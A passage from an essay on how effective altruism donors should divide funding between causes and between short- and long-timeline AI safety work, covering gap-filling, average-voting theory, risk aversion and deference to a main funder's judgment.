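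Later surveys allow a fairer comparison. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at the successor to these meetings how the movement should divide its resources. On average, they assigned 45 percent to longtermist causes. When the wider community answered a similar question in 2024, highly engaged respondents assigned 39 percent and the rest 30 percent. Leaders still favoured longtermism modestly more than highly engaged respondents did.

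The leaders disagreed considerably about the ideal allocation. They gave AI 27 percent on average, but individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 percent. A leader who wanted 5 percent for AI would have considered it overfunded at Todd's figure of 13 percent. The averages also change over time. Between 2019 and 2024, the leaders' ideal share for global health rose from about 11 to 16 percent, while their figure for AI barely changed. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the organisers had chosen the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding decisions, so part of any change may come from differences in who attended.

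One reader who read Todd's article in 2024 said that using the leaders' opinions to define the ideal "hasn't really aged well". The reader thought the leaders deserved much less deference after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The reader also pointed to people's own donations. Between 2020 and 2022, about two thirds of the donations recorded by Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, went to global health and animal welfare.

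Actual giving cannot replace the leaders' ideal in this calculation, because every gap would then be zero. Actual giving also depends on which causes donors are willing to consider. Todd noted that GiveWell attracts many people who give to global health and would not fund the other causes at all. But the objection does show that the leaders' figures reflect one group's preferences. A donor who accepts all of Todd's spending figures can still find different gaps if she wants a different split.

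### Whose money counts

Todd counted only donors who gave explicitly under the banner of effective altruism, which he called "a very vague boundary". He left out the Gates Foundation and the billions of dollars that others spend on global health, pandemic prevention and climate change.

Even within the movement, Todd's actual and ideal allocations may cover different pools of money. The 2019 survey asked leaders to consider some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work of the thousand or so most engaged people. Todd's estimate of actual spending also included about $105 million that other donors gave to global health, mostly through GiveWell. If the leaders in 2020 had the narrower pool in mind and none of that $105 million belongs in it, global poverty's actual share would fall from 30 to 17 percent and AI's would rise from 13 to 15 percent.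 This would remove more than half of global poverty's apparent excess over its ideal share.

Counting spending outside effective altruism can change the comparison even more. The question of which spending to count came up again in the comments on Ariel Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, which used later allocation figures to argue for gap-filling. One commenter asked why a donor should look only at the movement's own spending. Simnegar replied that this spending is far easier to measure, and that a donor might think other spending has a negligible effect by comparison. The commenter granted that it might be easier to measure, but said that looking only at this spending had odd effects. They had been considering projects to safeguard democracy for the sake of the long-term future, which looked badly neglected because hardly anyone in effective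 altruism funded them, even though the area seemed very large and well funded worldwide.

It is reasonable to start with the movement's own spending because it is easier to measure, but outside spending matters in some areas. If a government pays for a vaccination programme, a charity can no longer do good by paying for the same vaccinations. The marginal return depends on all the money available for the same opportunities, whoever provides it. Money for democracy in general would therefore count only to the extent that it funds the kinds of project the commenter had in mind.

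A donor who adds outside money to the actual column also needs a new ideal allocation. The leaders may have given global poverty only 9 percent partly because governments and large foundations already support it. If so, comparing that 9 percent with a total that includes government and foundation money would count the outside money twice.

Counting different funders can even reverse a trend. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that the movement's grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders and a fuller count of Open Philanthropy's grants. One commenter thought that most funding for the movement's charities probably came from grantmakers that nobody had counted, and suggested adding up everything the charities receive instead. Someone who had looked into this reported that the data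 were very hard to get.

### Shares and absolute sums

Another commenter on Simnegar's post argued that a donor who simply wants to do the most good should ignore percentages, because marginal returns depend on the absolute amount an area receives. Open Philanthropy's decisions greatly affect the value of the next dollar in an area if it provides most of the money there, but hardly affect it if it provides only a small part.

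If all the money comes from one pool and returns are logarithmic, budget shares and dollar amounts give the same ranking of areas, because doubling every budget halves every marginal return. The rankings can differ when some areas also receive outside money. Suppose the movement gives $10 million to each of two areas, and outsiders give $990 million to the first and nothing to the second. The areas have equal shares of the movement's budget, but another $10 million would raise total spending by 1 percent in the first and double it in the second.

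Comparing shares can also mislead, because a cause above its target share need not lose money if the others grow. Todd hoped the other areas would expand until global health fell to its target share, without necessarily cutting what it received. On his figures this was a distant prospect, since everything else would have had to grow from $454 million to about $2 billion a year for the $198 million of money and labour in global poverty to make up 9 percent of the total. Funding has since shifted somewhat in that direction. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), roughly half of the money moved in 2025 went to global health and 30 percent to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from about 20 percent in 2024. These figures leave out labour and cover a different set of funders, so they cannot simply replace Todd's.

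The comparison also covers mismatched periods, because the leaders gave their ideal for the movement's resources over several years, while Todd measured a single year's spending. He agreed with a commenter that the two could differ considerably, because some worldviews favour spending quickly and others favour saving. Todd thought global health was already spending at scale, while the other causes were still building capacity and working out what to support. A cause whose donors are saving will look underfunded in any one year.

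### Specific opportunities come first

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd called the portfolio a "top-down" approach and thought it was probably more important to work from the bottom up, by examining specific opportunities and comparing each with the minimum standard for funding. He said the portfolio should play a minor role in choosing a career, alongside personal fit, the skills and connections a job would build, and other ways of judging which problems are most pressing. He advised people who could work on either global health or an underfunded cause, and were unsure which was better for them, to lean away from global health.

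At least one reader planned to move donations out of global health because of the table. Another replied that this made sense only if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, and that neglect was just a rule of thumb for finding such places. A third thought the other causes already had plenty of money but too few good projects to spend it on.

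## The fund-manager example and what happens when everyone fills gaps

If enough readers of a table like Todd's moved their donations, the gaps in it would change and other donors would have reason to move theirs too. Ariel Simnegar's argument for gap-filling starts from a simpler case, in which only one person responds to the others. Alice and nine other managers each control $1 million of a $10 million fund. They will hold their investments for ten years and share the profit or loss equally. Alice thinks a mix of 70 percent stocks and 30 percent bonds offers the best return for the risk, but the other nine tell her they plan to hold only stocks.

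If Alice invested her own million the way she would like to invest the whole fund, the fund would be 97 percent stocks. If she bought only bonds, it would be 90 percent stocks, which is closer to her ideal. She should therefore put the whole million into bonds, even though she would hold more stocks than bonds in any fund she controlled alone.

Alice cares about the joint fund because her payout depends on it. Simnegar argued that donors should view charity the same way, since the people it helps do not care who paid. On this argument, each donor should fill gaps by giving to whatever is underfunded relative to the split that their own values favor.

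Simnegar's own giving is an example. Simnegar thinks longtermist work has the highest expected value and would give it the largest share of effective altruism's resources. But Simnegar is risk-averse and so wants a substantial share to go to reducing near-term suffering, which animal welfare work does most cheaply. According to figures from November 2023, longtermism received 16.2 percent of the movement's funding and animal welfare 5.5 percent. Simnegar judged animal welfare more underfunded and concluded that it was best to donate only there. An imaginary donor called Bob does not care about animals and wants 30 percent of the funding to go to global health and 70 percent to longtermism. Global health already received 70.4 percent, so Bob should give only to longtermism.

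A similar example appeared ten years earlier in a reader's response to *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (Ozy and Scott, 2014), a debate about whether effective altruists should spread their giving. The reader, called Zakharov, imagined a thousand people pooling their money, each choosing $1,000 of stock. Someone with good evidence that Google will rise should spend her whole $1,000 on Google unless the group already owns too much of it. Another reader replied that if the others were similar enough to have the same idea, the group would end up owning almost nothing but Google.

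Alice could have this problem too. Suppose all ten managers want 70 percent stocks and learn that last year's fund held only stocks. If they all correct this at once, they will all buy bonds and the fund will hold no stocks. If they choose one at a time and can see the running total, three will buy bonds and seven will buy stocks.

Scott Alexander, the second debater, suggested that donors who had to give at the same time, without knowing what others gave, might do best to divide their gifts in the proportions they hoped everyone would use. He didn't think real donors were in that position, because they can look up charities' budgets online. But donors can learn little from a published budget about what others will do next. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman discussed a friend's version of the problem in *Diversity In Giving* (2011). The friend thought that people whose choices are correlated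 should perhaps spread their gifts or choose partly at random. Kaufman agreed that this would work, but pointed out that charities spend staff time processing each donation. He suggested giving instead to an evaluator such as GiveWell, which could pass the money on where there was still room for more funding, or to a charity large enough to divide the money among its own projects.

### Kaufman's hundred managers

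The ten managers who all bought bonds had the same ideal, so better information alone would have prevented their mistake. Better information does not help when people disagree about the ideal. Kaufman thought Simnegar's argument was right in some sense, but to him there seemed to be "something uncooperative and possibly destructive about it". He imagined 100 managers with equal budgets, of whom 50 want only stocks and 50 want an even split. If they all invest sincerely, each dividing their own money the way they would like to divide the whole fund, the fund will be 75 percent stocks. If they all fill gaps, the second group will buy only bonds and the fund will be 50 percent stocks, exactly as that group wanted. The first group cannot raise the share of stocks, because all its money is already in them.

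Kaufman thought 75:25 was essentially the right result if the two groups were equally likely to be correct. The formula for the ideal split supports this, since with logarithmic returns and equal stakes, 75:25 does the most expected good for someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right. He also asked whether Alice was unthinkingly overriding a considered decision by the other nine, which is a separate objection about treating other people's choices as evidence.

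The second group doesn't always get the overall portfolio it wants. If 60 managers wanted only stocks and 40 wanted an even split, stocks would make up 80 percent of the total if everyone invested sincerely. If the second group filled gaps instead, the share would be 60 percent, still ten points above that group's ideal. If the group sizes were reversed, gap-filling would bring the share to 50 percent, and the second group would still have some of its own money in stocks.

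### Where the joint fund settles

Economists study this problem as "average voting", in which each person names a number and the group adopts the average, sometimes weighting some people more than others. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, point out that several tax systems work this way. French companies, for example, must pay a training tax but can choose which schools or programmes receive it. The overall division of the money is an average of the companies' choices, weighted by how much each one pays. Donors choosing between two timelines divide the field's money the same way, except that they give voluntarily.

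The analysis assumes that each person has an ideal and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal. A manager who thinks the fund has too little in stocks will buy more until it reaches her ideal or she runs out of money. In a large group nobody can move the fund far, so almost everyone ends up holding only stocks or only bonds. With equal budgets, the share of the fund in stocks is then the same as the share of managers who want more stocks than it holds. If F(y) is the share of managers whose ideal is y or less, the fund settles where

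y = 1 − F(y)

There is only one such point, because the number of managers who want more stocks falls as the fund's holding rises.

Suppose many donors with equal budgets fund AI safety, and their ideal shares for short timelines range evenly from 60 to 100 percent. Sincere giving would put 80 percent of the money into short timelines, but mutual gap-filling would put about 71 percent there. About 71 percent of donors would then want more for short timelines and give only to them. The other 29 percent would give only to long timelines, even though they all want most of the field's money to go to short ones.

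Donors with moderate views have an advantage because they have more room to exaggerate. Someone who wants 95 percent to go to short timelines can give only five points more, while someone who wants 60 percent can go down to zero. Renault and Trannoy show that with equal budgets and a large population, the result is never more extreme than the median person's ideal and lies on the same side of 50 percent.

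Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, also calculated how far the result can depart from the average ideal. If that average is m, the result for a large group falls between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. The average ideal in Kaufman's example is 75 percent, which gives a lower limit of exactly 50 percent. His result is at that limit, so his example is as extreme as it could be for that average. Renault and Trannoy put the largest possible distortion at about 21 points. That is correct when the average ideal is 50 percent, but their formula allows 25 points when it is 25 or 75 percent.

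Once everyone has adjusted, no group of managers can coordinate a change that benefits all its members. Simnegar compared mutual gap-filling to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison does not fit a choice between two options, because when Kaufman's fund moves from 75 to 50 percent stocks, half the managers lose and the other half gain. It may fit better with more options, such as Cotton-Barratt's four timelines. According to *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), a group with three or more projects can settle on one division even though another would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

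People do exaggerate in practice, but not always as much as the theory predicts. Puppe and Rollmann assigned each member of a five-person group an ideal division of a fixed budget among three projects, then averaged the divisions the members proposed. Participants largely proposed extreme divisions when the best strategy was easy to see, but used the best strategy less often when it was harder to work out. In an earlier experiment, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), groups chose a single quantity. Renault and Trannoy summarise the result as falling between what sincere and strategic voting would have produced. They also note that French firms, especially small ones, typically give their whole training tax to one institution when they could divide it. That fits the theory, but a small firm might also do it to save paperwork. Kaufman's 50 percent is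 therefore best seen as a limit, and a group in which only some people fill gaps would end up between 50 and 75 percent.

### A main funder that fills gaps too

Budgets in AI safety are far from equal, so the result depends on how much money each side has. Suppose the field spends $200 million a year, with $160 million from the main funder and $40 million from small donors. The main funder wants 80 percent of the total to go to short-timelines work, and the small donors all want 40 percent. The table shows what happens when each side either gives sincerely or fills gaps.

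| Who fills gaps | Main funder, short / long ($ million) | Small donors, short / long ($ million) | Field's share for short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 128 / 32 | 16 / 24 | 72% |
| Small donors only | 128 / 32 | 0 / 40 | 64% |
| Main funder only | 144 / 16 | 16 / 24 | 80% |
| Both | 160 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 80% |

If the main funder keeps to its own 80:20 split, gap-filling works for the small donors. They lower short timelines' share of the field's funding from 72 to 64 percent, eight points closer to their ideal. But that share is now too low for the main funder. If it fills gaps too, it moves its $32 million from long timelines to short ones, and the share rises to 80 percent. This is exactly what the main funder wanted, and it leaves the small donors further from their ideal than if everyone had given sincerely.

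Once the main funder responds this way, the small donors' choice makes no difference to the totals. As long as the main funder still has long-timeline grants to cut, each extra dollar from a small donor adds 80 cents to short timelines and 20 cents to long ones, whichever side she gives it to. The small donors can prevent this only if they have more money than the main funder wants the field to spend on long timelines. If they had 30 percent of the total instead of 20 and gave it all to long timelines, the main funder could put everything it had into short timelines and still bring their share to only 70 percent, not the 80 percent it wants.

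In the last row, the main funder wants a fifth of the field's money to go to long timelines but gives nothing to them itself, so its grants are as poor a guide to its views as a small gap-filler's.

Swapping the two sides' money may also affect the quality of the grants. A commenter on Simnegar's post pointed out that large donors can have an advantage with projects that are hard to judge without consulting experts, or that need a large, guaranteed source of funding. Small donors might therefore achieve less with their $40 million than the main funder did with its $32 million. Another reader suggested that small donors could add to grants the main funder had already made, but that would not help if the main funder had left long-timeline work entirely.

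Kaufman saw no problem with filling a gap if the main funder did not mind others filling it. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from several areas, including wild animals and digital minds. Kaufman said this was because Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money, wanted to pick its battles, not because Open Philanthropy thought these areas should receive less. Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had written that he was "explicitly pro-funding by others". In such a case, the main funder has no reason to cancel out what small donors do. A gap caused by a disagreement about timelines is different, because the main funder thinks the money should go to the other side.

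### The incentive to hide plans

Kaufman worried most about secrecy. He argued that each fund manager does better by concealing their allocation, and he feared that Open Philanthropy might make its grants secret or that people might lie in surveys about how they divide their donations. In his example, the managers who want only stocks gain the most from concealment. The others buy only bonds because they know how much of the fund is in stocks. If they thought it held less in stocks, they would buy some themselves.

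In the $200 million example, the small donors benefit if the main funder commits to its 80:20 division before learning what they will do. But keeping their gifts secret would not be enough to get this benefit. A main funder that knows they want 40 percent for short timelines can predict that they will give only to long ones, and can move its money in advance. They would also have to hide their opinions or pretend to agree with the main funder. That would undermine gap-filling, since comparisons like Todd's depend on published grants and honest survey answers.

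The incentive is much weaker for an ordinary donor. Renault and Trannoy report that a large group reaches the same outcome whether or not its members know each other's ideals. One donor among thousands gains almost nothing by hiding a $20,000 gift. Secrecy mostly benefits the main funder and donors large enough, alone or as a group, to make that funder respond.

Simnegar accepted that these consequences were bad but attributed them to applying game theory to donations in general, not to gap-filling in particular. A donor who cared only about not replacing other people's gifts would also hide his values, wait for other funders to act and then give in secret. Simnegar called such norms "awful" and agreed that donors should not take game theory that far, but thought they could still learn from it.

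The reply is right that anyone who adjusts their giving to what others do gives those others a reason to hide their plans. But Simnegar did not say how far a donor should go, and admitted that someone who gives sincerely while everyone else fills gaps may have less influence than is fair. Small donors and a main funder would need an agreed rule to avoid this, and GiveWell's work on sharing funding gaps is one attempt to find such a rule.

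### Whose risk counts

Another commenter objecting to Simnegar's argument doubted that Open Philanthropy, the main funder, splits its money only because of diminishing returns. It might also want to limit the risk of achieving nothing, protect its reputation, or feel a duty to certain causes. The commenter argued that if these are good reasons for Open Philanthropy, they are also good reasons for an individual donor, who should then perhaps split her gifts instead of giving everything to the most underfunded cause. To the commenter, it seemed arbitrary to worry that the whole movement might achieve nothing but not that one's own donations might. The commenter added that if only the risk to the whole movement matters, Open Philanthropy should not diversify either.

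The objection conflates two kinds of risk aversion that Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates. People may want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, or they may want to avoid doing no good themselves. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that only the second gives an ordinary donor a reason to split. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better on average, but that each charity has a 50 percent chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits his money, the chance that he achieves nothing falls to perhaps 25 percent. That is a reason to split if he wants to avoid achieving nothing, but not if he wants to avoid risk in the total amount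 of good in the world.

A gap-filler may have to take more risk with her own giving to reduce the field's overall risk. A donor who believes in short timelines but funds a student programme expects her gift to achieve little. But if the field has put almost everything into short timelines, her gift does the most good when timelines are long, which is the scenario the field is least prepared for.

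Greaves and colleagues also show that avoiding risk to one's own contribution can make the world worse for certain. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both men choose a risky one, exactly one project will succeed. Two risky projects are therefore certain to save four lives and do no harm. If both men are averse enough to the risk of achieving nothing themselves, they will choose the safe projects, which save the same four lives but also do harm.

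The commenter's charge of inconsistency therefore fails if the main funder is worried about the field's portfolio as a whole. A funder with 80 percent of the money has to split its budget to reduce the field's exposure to one timeline, while a small donor with the same concern does the most by giving everything to the neglected side. Concerns about reputation and duty are different, because an individual donor may share them. Simnegar also admitted to wanting to have personally made a difference, a wish that favours less risky projects. Greaves and colleagues do not call such a wish wrong, but they deny that it is pure benevolence.

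Philosophers still disagree about whether risk gives individuals a reason to split their donations. Lara Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that avoiding risk or unclear odds can be a good reason to divide one's money among several charities. But she asks how to do the most good with a particular sum, whereas a gap-filler asks how that sum changes a much larger total. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people should not be risk-averse at all when choosing on behalf of others, and that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grantmakers rather than typical individuals. *Better difference-making views* offers ways of caring about the difference one makes that avoid the problems Greaves and colleagues describe, for example by not measuring every choice against doing nothing.

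Some practical advice still treats each donor's portfolio separately. *Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, recommends that donors diversify their grants and take more risk within them. This may protect a wealthy donor from relying on one bad grant, but it does not ensure that the field's funding is well divided. If every donor followed the advice by giving 90 percent to a range of short-timeline projects and 10 percent to long-timeline ones, the field as a whole would still have the same split.

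## A donor who partly trusts the main funder: does gap-filling count its judgment twice?

In the examples so far, each donor sticks to her own ideal split, whatever anyone else thinks. That is hard to defend if she believes the main funder knows more about AI than she does. Suppose a donor has $20,000 and thinks, on her own evidence, that 40 percent of the field's money should go to short-timeline work. The main funder thinks 80 percent should, and 80 percent does, because the funder provides most of the money. She respects its judgment, so she raises her own figure. But she still gives everything to long-timeline work, because the field's share for short timelines is above even her new figure.

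The worry that the donor counts the funder's judgment twice covers three different objections. First, the field's allocation is itself evidence, so what looks like a gap may be a considered decision. Second, the funder's view influences both her ideal split and the existing funding she compares it with. Third, the funder may already have adjusted its grants for what everyone else gives, in which case its split does not show how it thinks the field's money should be divided.

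### How far to move towards the funder

The donor's 40 percent is her independent view. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines this as what a person would believe before adjusting for the fact that others disagree. This view can reflect other people's reasons, as far as she knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold their opinions. Her all-things-considered view also gives weight to those opinions, depending on how much she trusts the people who hold them.

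Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for giving other people's judgments a great deal of weight. Suppose Adam is 80 percent confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent confident. They are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's arguments. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, has no reason to prefer either of them, so he would do best to say 60 percent. Over thousands of such disputes, he would make smaller errors this way than by leaning towards one side. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so Lewis concludes that they should both say 60 percent too. If one of them were a better judge, that person's estimate would deserve more weight.

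Averaging the donor's 40 percent with the funder's 80 percent gives 60 percent. If she gives the funder's view four times the weight of her own, her ideal is (40 + 4 × 80) / 5 = 72 percent. The table shows how the weighting changes the case for long timelines if returns are logarithmic. The last column shows how many cents of long-timeline spending each short-timeline dollar would also have to be worth in a long-timeline world for the two sides to be equally good.

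| Weight on the funder's view | Donor's ideal share for short timelines | Good done by a long-timeline dollar, relative to a short-timeline one | Overlap that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6.0 | 50 cents |
| Equal to her own | 60% | 2.7 | 25 cents |
| Four times her own | 72% | 1.6 | 10 cents |
| All of it | 80% | 1.0 | none |

As long as she keeps any weight on her own 40 percent, the average stays below 80 and long timelines remain underfunded. But the more she defers, the less overlap it takes to overturn the advice. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that most of this work is worth doing even under long timelines. If that is right, the overlap could easily exceed 10 cents on the dollar. A donor who trusts the funder enough to reach 72 percent should probably trust it on this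 point too, which leaves her little reason to prefer long timelines.

### An oversight or a decision

Kaufman asked whether the fund managers who chose only stocks had made "a thoughtful decision you are unthinkingly countering". A grantmaker in the comments on *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* had a similar worry about their own grants. The other funders in effective altruism may be the people whose judgment a grantmaker trusts most, so their neglect of an opportunity might be a reason to doubt it, which is the opposite of what Simnegar recommended. The two views differ on how often neglect is a mistake. A passage in *The train to crazy town* supports Simnegar's view, presenting an all-in donation to a neglected cause as a way to make up for others' "mistaken neglect".

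Suppose the donor thinks there is an even chance that the funder has compared the timelines carefully. If it has, she would move only to 60 percent. If it has not, its split gives her no new information and she would stay at 40. Her ideal is then about 50 percent, and a long-timeline dollar does four times as much good as a short-timeline one.

Coefficient Giving has been fairly open about why gaps arise. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a commenter who had made grants for another funder named five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million. The commenter could not see why they still had gaps if Coefficient Giving had so much money to give. One of its grantmakers replied with several possible reasons:

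- The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and other money is scarcer.
- More money would do some good there, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of a grant.
- The organisation has only recently become able to use more, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting in a queue.

The grantmaker added that Coefficient Giving sometimes had specific information that made it less optimistic about a group. So a gap can reflect a negative judgment, but it can also come from a staff shortage or the grantee's own wishes.

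Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that other donors can correct the organisation's blind spots. The organisation admits it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical safety work. It also says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, including some that Good Ventures doesn't want to fund. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* says that Coefficient Giving could also easily miss new groups that need less than $250,000.

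Most of this evidence is about individual organisations. A shortage of staff could leave gaps on both sides of the portfolio, so it does not explain why one side gets four times as much as the other. A tilt towards short timelines is more likely to be deliberate. Coefficient Giving set up a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. According to the recruitment post, the funder's staff spent more time creating organisations to fill critical gaps as its timelines shortened. They had to close a call for proposals to make time for this, although they would have preferred to do both, so even a deliberate change of direction can leave gaps that the funder regrets.

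The funder may have already rejected the particular programme the donor wants to support. If her ideal is 60 percent, a sound long-timeline programme does about 2.7 times as much good per dollar as the short-timeline alternative, so she should still choose it unless there is more than about a 62 percent chance that the funder knows something that makes it worthless. If her ideal is 72 percent, that threshold falls to 36 percent. Asking the programme whether it has applied for a grant, and what happened, could help her more than a better estimate of the field's split.

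### Where a second count comes in

The funder's opinion and its money give the donor different information. Suppose an accounting error had divided the money 80:20 in favor of short-timeline work. That division would be no evidence about the ideal split, but the donor would still have to take it into account because it would lower returns on short-timeline work. If the funder lost its fortune, its money would no longer affect returns, but its opinion would be as well informed as before. The donor can therefore use the opinion to set the ideal split and the money to find the gap without counting the funder's judgment twice.

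The same opinion can count twice if donors defer to the funder and then do not fill gaps. In the previous section's example, the main funder gives $160 million, split 80:20 between two areas, and small donors give $40 million in total. The small donors' independent view is again that the first area should get 40 percent, and the main funder does not respond to what they do. If each side's view deserves weight in proportion to its money, the ideal share for the first area is 72 percent.

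| Small donors' ideal for short timelines | How they give | Their gifts, short / long ($ million) | Field's share for short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent view, 40% | Sincerely | 16 / 24 | 72% |
| Independent view, 40% | Filling gaps | 0 / 40 | 64% |
| All-things-considered view, 72% | Sincerely | 28.8 / 11.2 | 78.4% |
| All-things-considered view, 72% | Filling gaps | 16 / 24 | 72% |

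If the small donors defer and then divide their own money 72:28, the field ends up at 78.4 percent, and the funder's view counts twice, once through its own grants and again through theirs. If they defer and fill gaps, they subtract the funder's grants from a total that already reflects its view, which leaves exactly the 16:24 division they would have made without deferring. Deference also removes the conflict in Kaufman's example, because if his hundred managers all averaged one another's views, they would all want 75 percent stocks.

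I weighted the views by money only to make the arithmetic clear.

 

The weights should depend on how good each side's judgment is, not on the size of its budget. With equal weights, the small donors' ideal is 60 percent. They would give all $40 million to long timelines and bring the field to 64 percent, just as if they had not deferred.

The exchange under MichaelA's post shows why it matters whether the ideal portfolio is based on independent or all-things-considered views. MichaelA reports independent views but makes decisions on all-things-considered ones. A commenter, xccf, suggested acting on independent views, because the community's choices would then add up to something like the average of its members' opinions. If everyone acted on the same all-things-considered view, they might all focus on the most likely scenario. MichaelA replied that people could keep track of the uncertainty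 in that view and take a portfolio approach. xccf answered that they would also need to see where resources were already going.

A gap-filler can use her all-things-considered view without just funding what everyone else funds, because she has looked at where resources are going. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks economists should reach their conclusions independently but should carry out the consensus policy if made dictator. A donor choosing an ideal split is in the dictator's position, because she is asking how she would divide everyone's money. She should therefore base the split on her all-things-considered view.

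She can still count an opinion twice while working out that view. If she averages her 40 percent with the funder's stated 80 percent, and then averages the result with the 80 percent she infers from its grants, she gets 70 percent. The statement and the grants reflect the same judgment, so she has given it three times the weight of her own. Lewis also warns of the opposite mistake. If she reaches 60 percent and then moves back to 50 because she still finds her own arguments convincing, she has counted her own view twice.

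Double-counting of impact is a separate problem. If a donor and a foundation each pay half the cost of a student programme that needed both contributions, and each claims credit for all 100 graduates, together they have claimed 200. 80,000 Hours says that when people's actions are "coupled" in this way, they should be judged as a single agent. This affects how much credit each can take, but not which timeline is underfunded.

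### What the funder's split shows about its beliefs

A funder that responds to other donors will not divide its own grants the way it wants the field's total funding divided. Coefficient Giving says that, all else equal, it prefers causes that get less attention from other donors, businesses and governments. One commenter on Simnegar's post said the organisation was already treating the rest of the world the way Simnegar wanted small donors to treat Coefficient Giving. It has long been interested in "philanthropic coordination theory", which Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking*, listed among the questions that might change its strategy.

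In the $200 million field, a gap-filling main funder that wanted an 80:20 split put all its own money into short timelines, because the small donors gave only to long ones. If the small donors gave their $40 million to short timelines instead, the main funder would give $120 million to short timelines and $40 million to long ones. Its own grants would be 100 percent short-timeline in the first case and 75 percent in the second, though its ideal is 80 percent in both. A donor who mistook those grants for the funder's ideal, and weighted that ideal equally with her own, would arrive at 70 or 57.5 percent instead of 60, and would still give to long timelines. But if she gave the funder's ideal four times the weight of her own, reading it as 100 percent would take her to 88 percent, and she would wrongly switch to short timelines.

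The field's total is a better guide when the funder fills gaps, but it can also mislead. A funder that already gives everything to short timelines has no long-timeline grants left to cut. It may want 95 percent of the field's funding to go to short timelines but be unable to raise the share above 80 percent.

Even a donor who knows the funder's ideal split can't infer from it alone how likely the funder thinks short timelines are. If the funder thinks work has twice as much leverage when timelines are short, it needs only a 67 percent credence in short timelines to want an 80:20 split. A donor who took the 80 percent as a probability and then multiplied by leverage herself would count leverage twice and get an ideal share of 89 percent. But Coefficient Giving says it generally divides money between broad worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. If it treated timelines the same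 way, an 80:20 split would mean an 80 percent credence.

In practice, Coefficient Giving does not label its AI grants by timeline. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, sort them into work that makes AI's capabilities and risks more visible, work on safeguards, and work that builds up the field's people and institutions. They also say that the organisation deliberately supports experts who disagree with it and with each other. Apart from the team that plans for short timelines, its AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across timelines. It is also preparing for a possible wave of new donors, so its current grants may partly reflect what it expects others to fund later. A donor would learn more about its staff's beliefs about timelines from their forecasts than from their grants.

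### When deference reverses the advice

The donor's average can rise above 80 percent if she also trusts people whose figures are higher than the funder's. Suppose she consults three researchers who each want 95 percent of the money to go to short timelines, and gives all five views equal weight. Her ideal becomes (40 + 80 + 3 × 95) / 5 = 81 percent. Short timelines are slightly underfunded by that estimate, so she gives them her whole $20,000, even though her independent figure is 40 percent. With only two such researchers, the average would be 77.5 percent and she would give to long timelines.

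The result therefore depends on whether the three researchers formed their opinions separately. If two of them adopted the third's figure, she has only three independent opinions, averaging about 72 percent, and her money should go to long timelines.

Lewis shows how such errors arise by adding a third person to the oak tree example. Beatrice hears Adam's 80 percent and moves from 40 to 60. Charlie's independent view is 40 percent, the same as Beatrice's original view. The three independent views average 53 percent, but if Beatrice shares only her revised view, Charlie averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60 percent, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

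The error grows as more people join. Suppose nine donors each start at 40 percent and, one after another, average their own view with the funder's 80 percent and the views earlier donors have announced. All nine end up at 60 percent, and a tenth person would see nine donors who apparently agree. The average of the ten independent views, including the funder's, is only 44 percent. At that figure, a long-timeline dollar does about five times as much good as a short-timeline one, almost twice the advantage that the donors' announced views imply. A survey of leaders' ideal allocations could have the same flaw if respondents had deferred to one another before answering.

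In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that this was happening with AI timelines. Many people stated a view, but few seemed to have worked one out, and everything they knew might come from the same ten or so people, which would make them too confident. A commenter cited laboratory experiments from 1998 in which a few misleading early signals led to a series of wrong decisions that continued even after better evidence appeared.

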